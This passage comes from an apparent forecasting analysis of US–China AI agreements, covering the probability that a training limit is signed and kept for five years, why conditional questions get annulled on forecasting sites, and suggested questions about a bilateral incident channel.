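Any gap left after that is a real disagreement, and it is reasonable to move partway towards the crowd, especially when the crowd doesn't seem to have used the same base rates. If the crowd's adjusted figure is 4% and the calculated one is 2%, averaging them gives 3%, which would raise the chance of a limit that is signed and then lasts five years from about 1% to 1.5%. The adjusted figures range from just under 2% to nearly 4%, but the higher ones depend on generous guesses about verification, so the estimate can stay at 2%.

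### Forecasts about keeping an accord

Almost all of these questions are about whether governments will make an accord. The "party" question comes closest to an exception, because a country that joined a treaty and left before 2030 might not count. None is about whether an existing AI accord will still be working in five years.

One reason is that a question about whether countries will keep a future treaty has to be conditional on the treaty existing. If the condition fails, the site annuls the question and nobody gets a score, as happened to half of the TikTok question. With a 2% chance of signature, a question about whether the United States and China would keep a limit on AI training has a 98% chance of being annulled, so few people will put effort into forecasting it.

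The incident channel doesn't have this problem, since both governments have already announced it. Anyone could post the question about the end of 2028 on a forecasting site now. A second question, on whether the two governments will name contact points or announce a test by mid-2027, would resolve much sooner and feed directly into the forecast. The earlier check on the 62% forecast used a 40% chance that they will do one of these and a 20% chance that officials will not meet again. If a crowd forecast with many participants gave 20% and 40% instead, the 62% would fall to about 57%.
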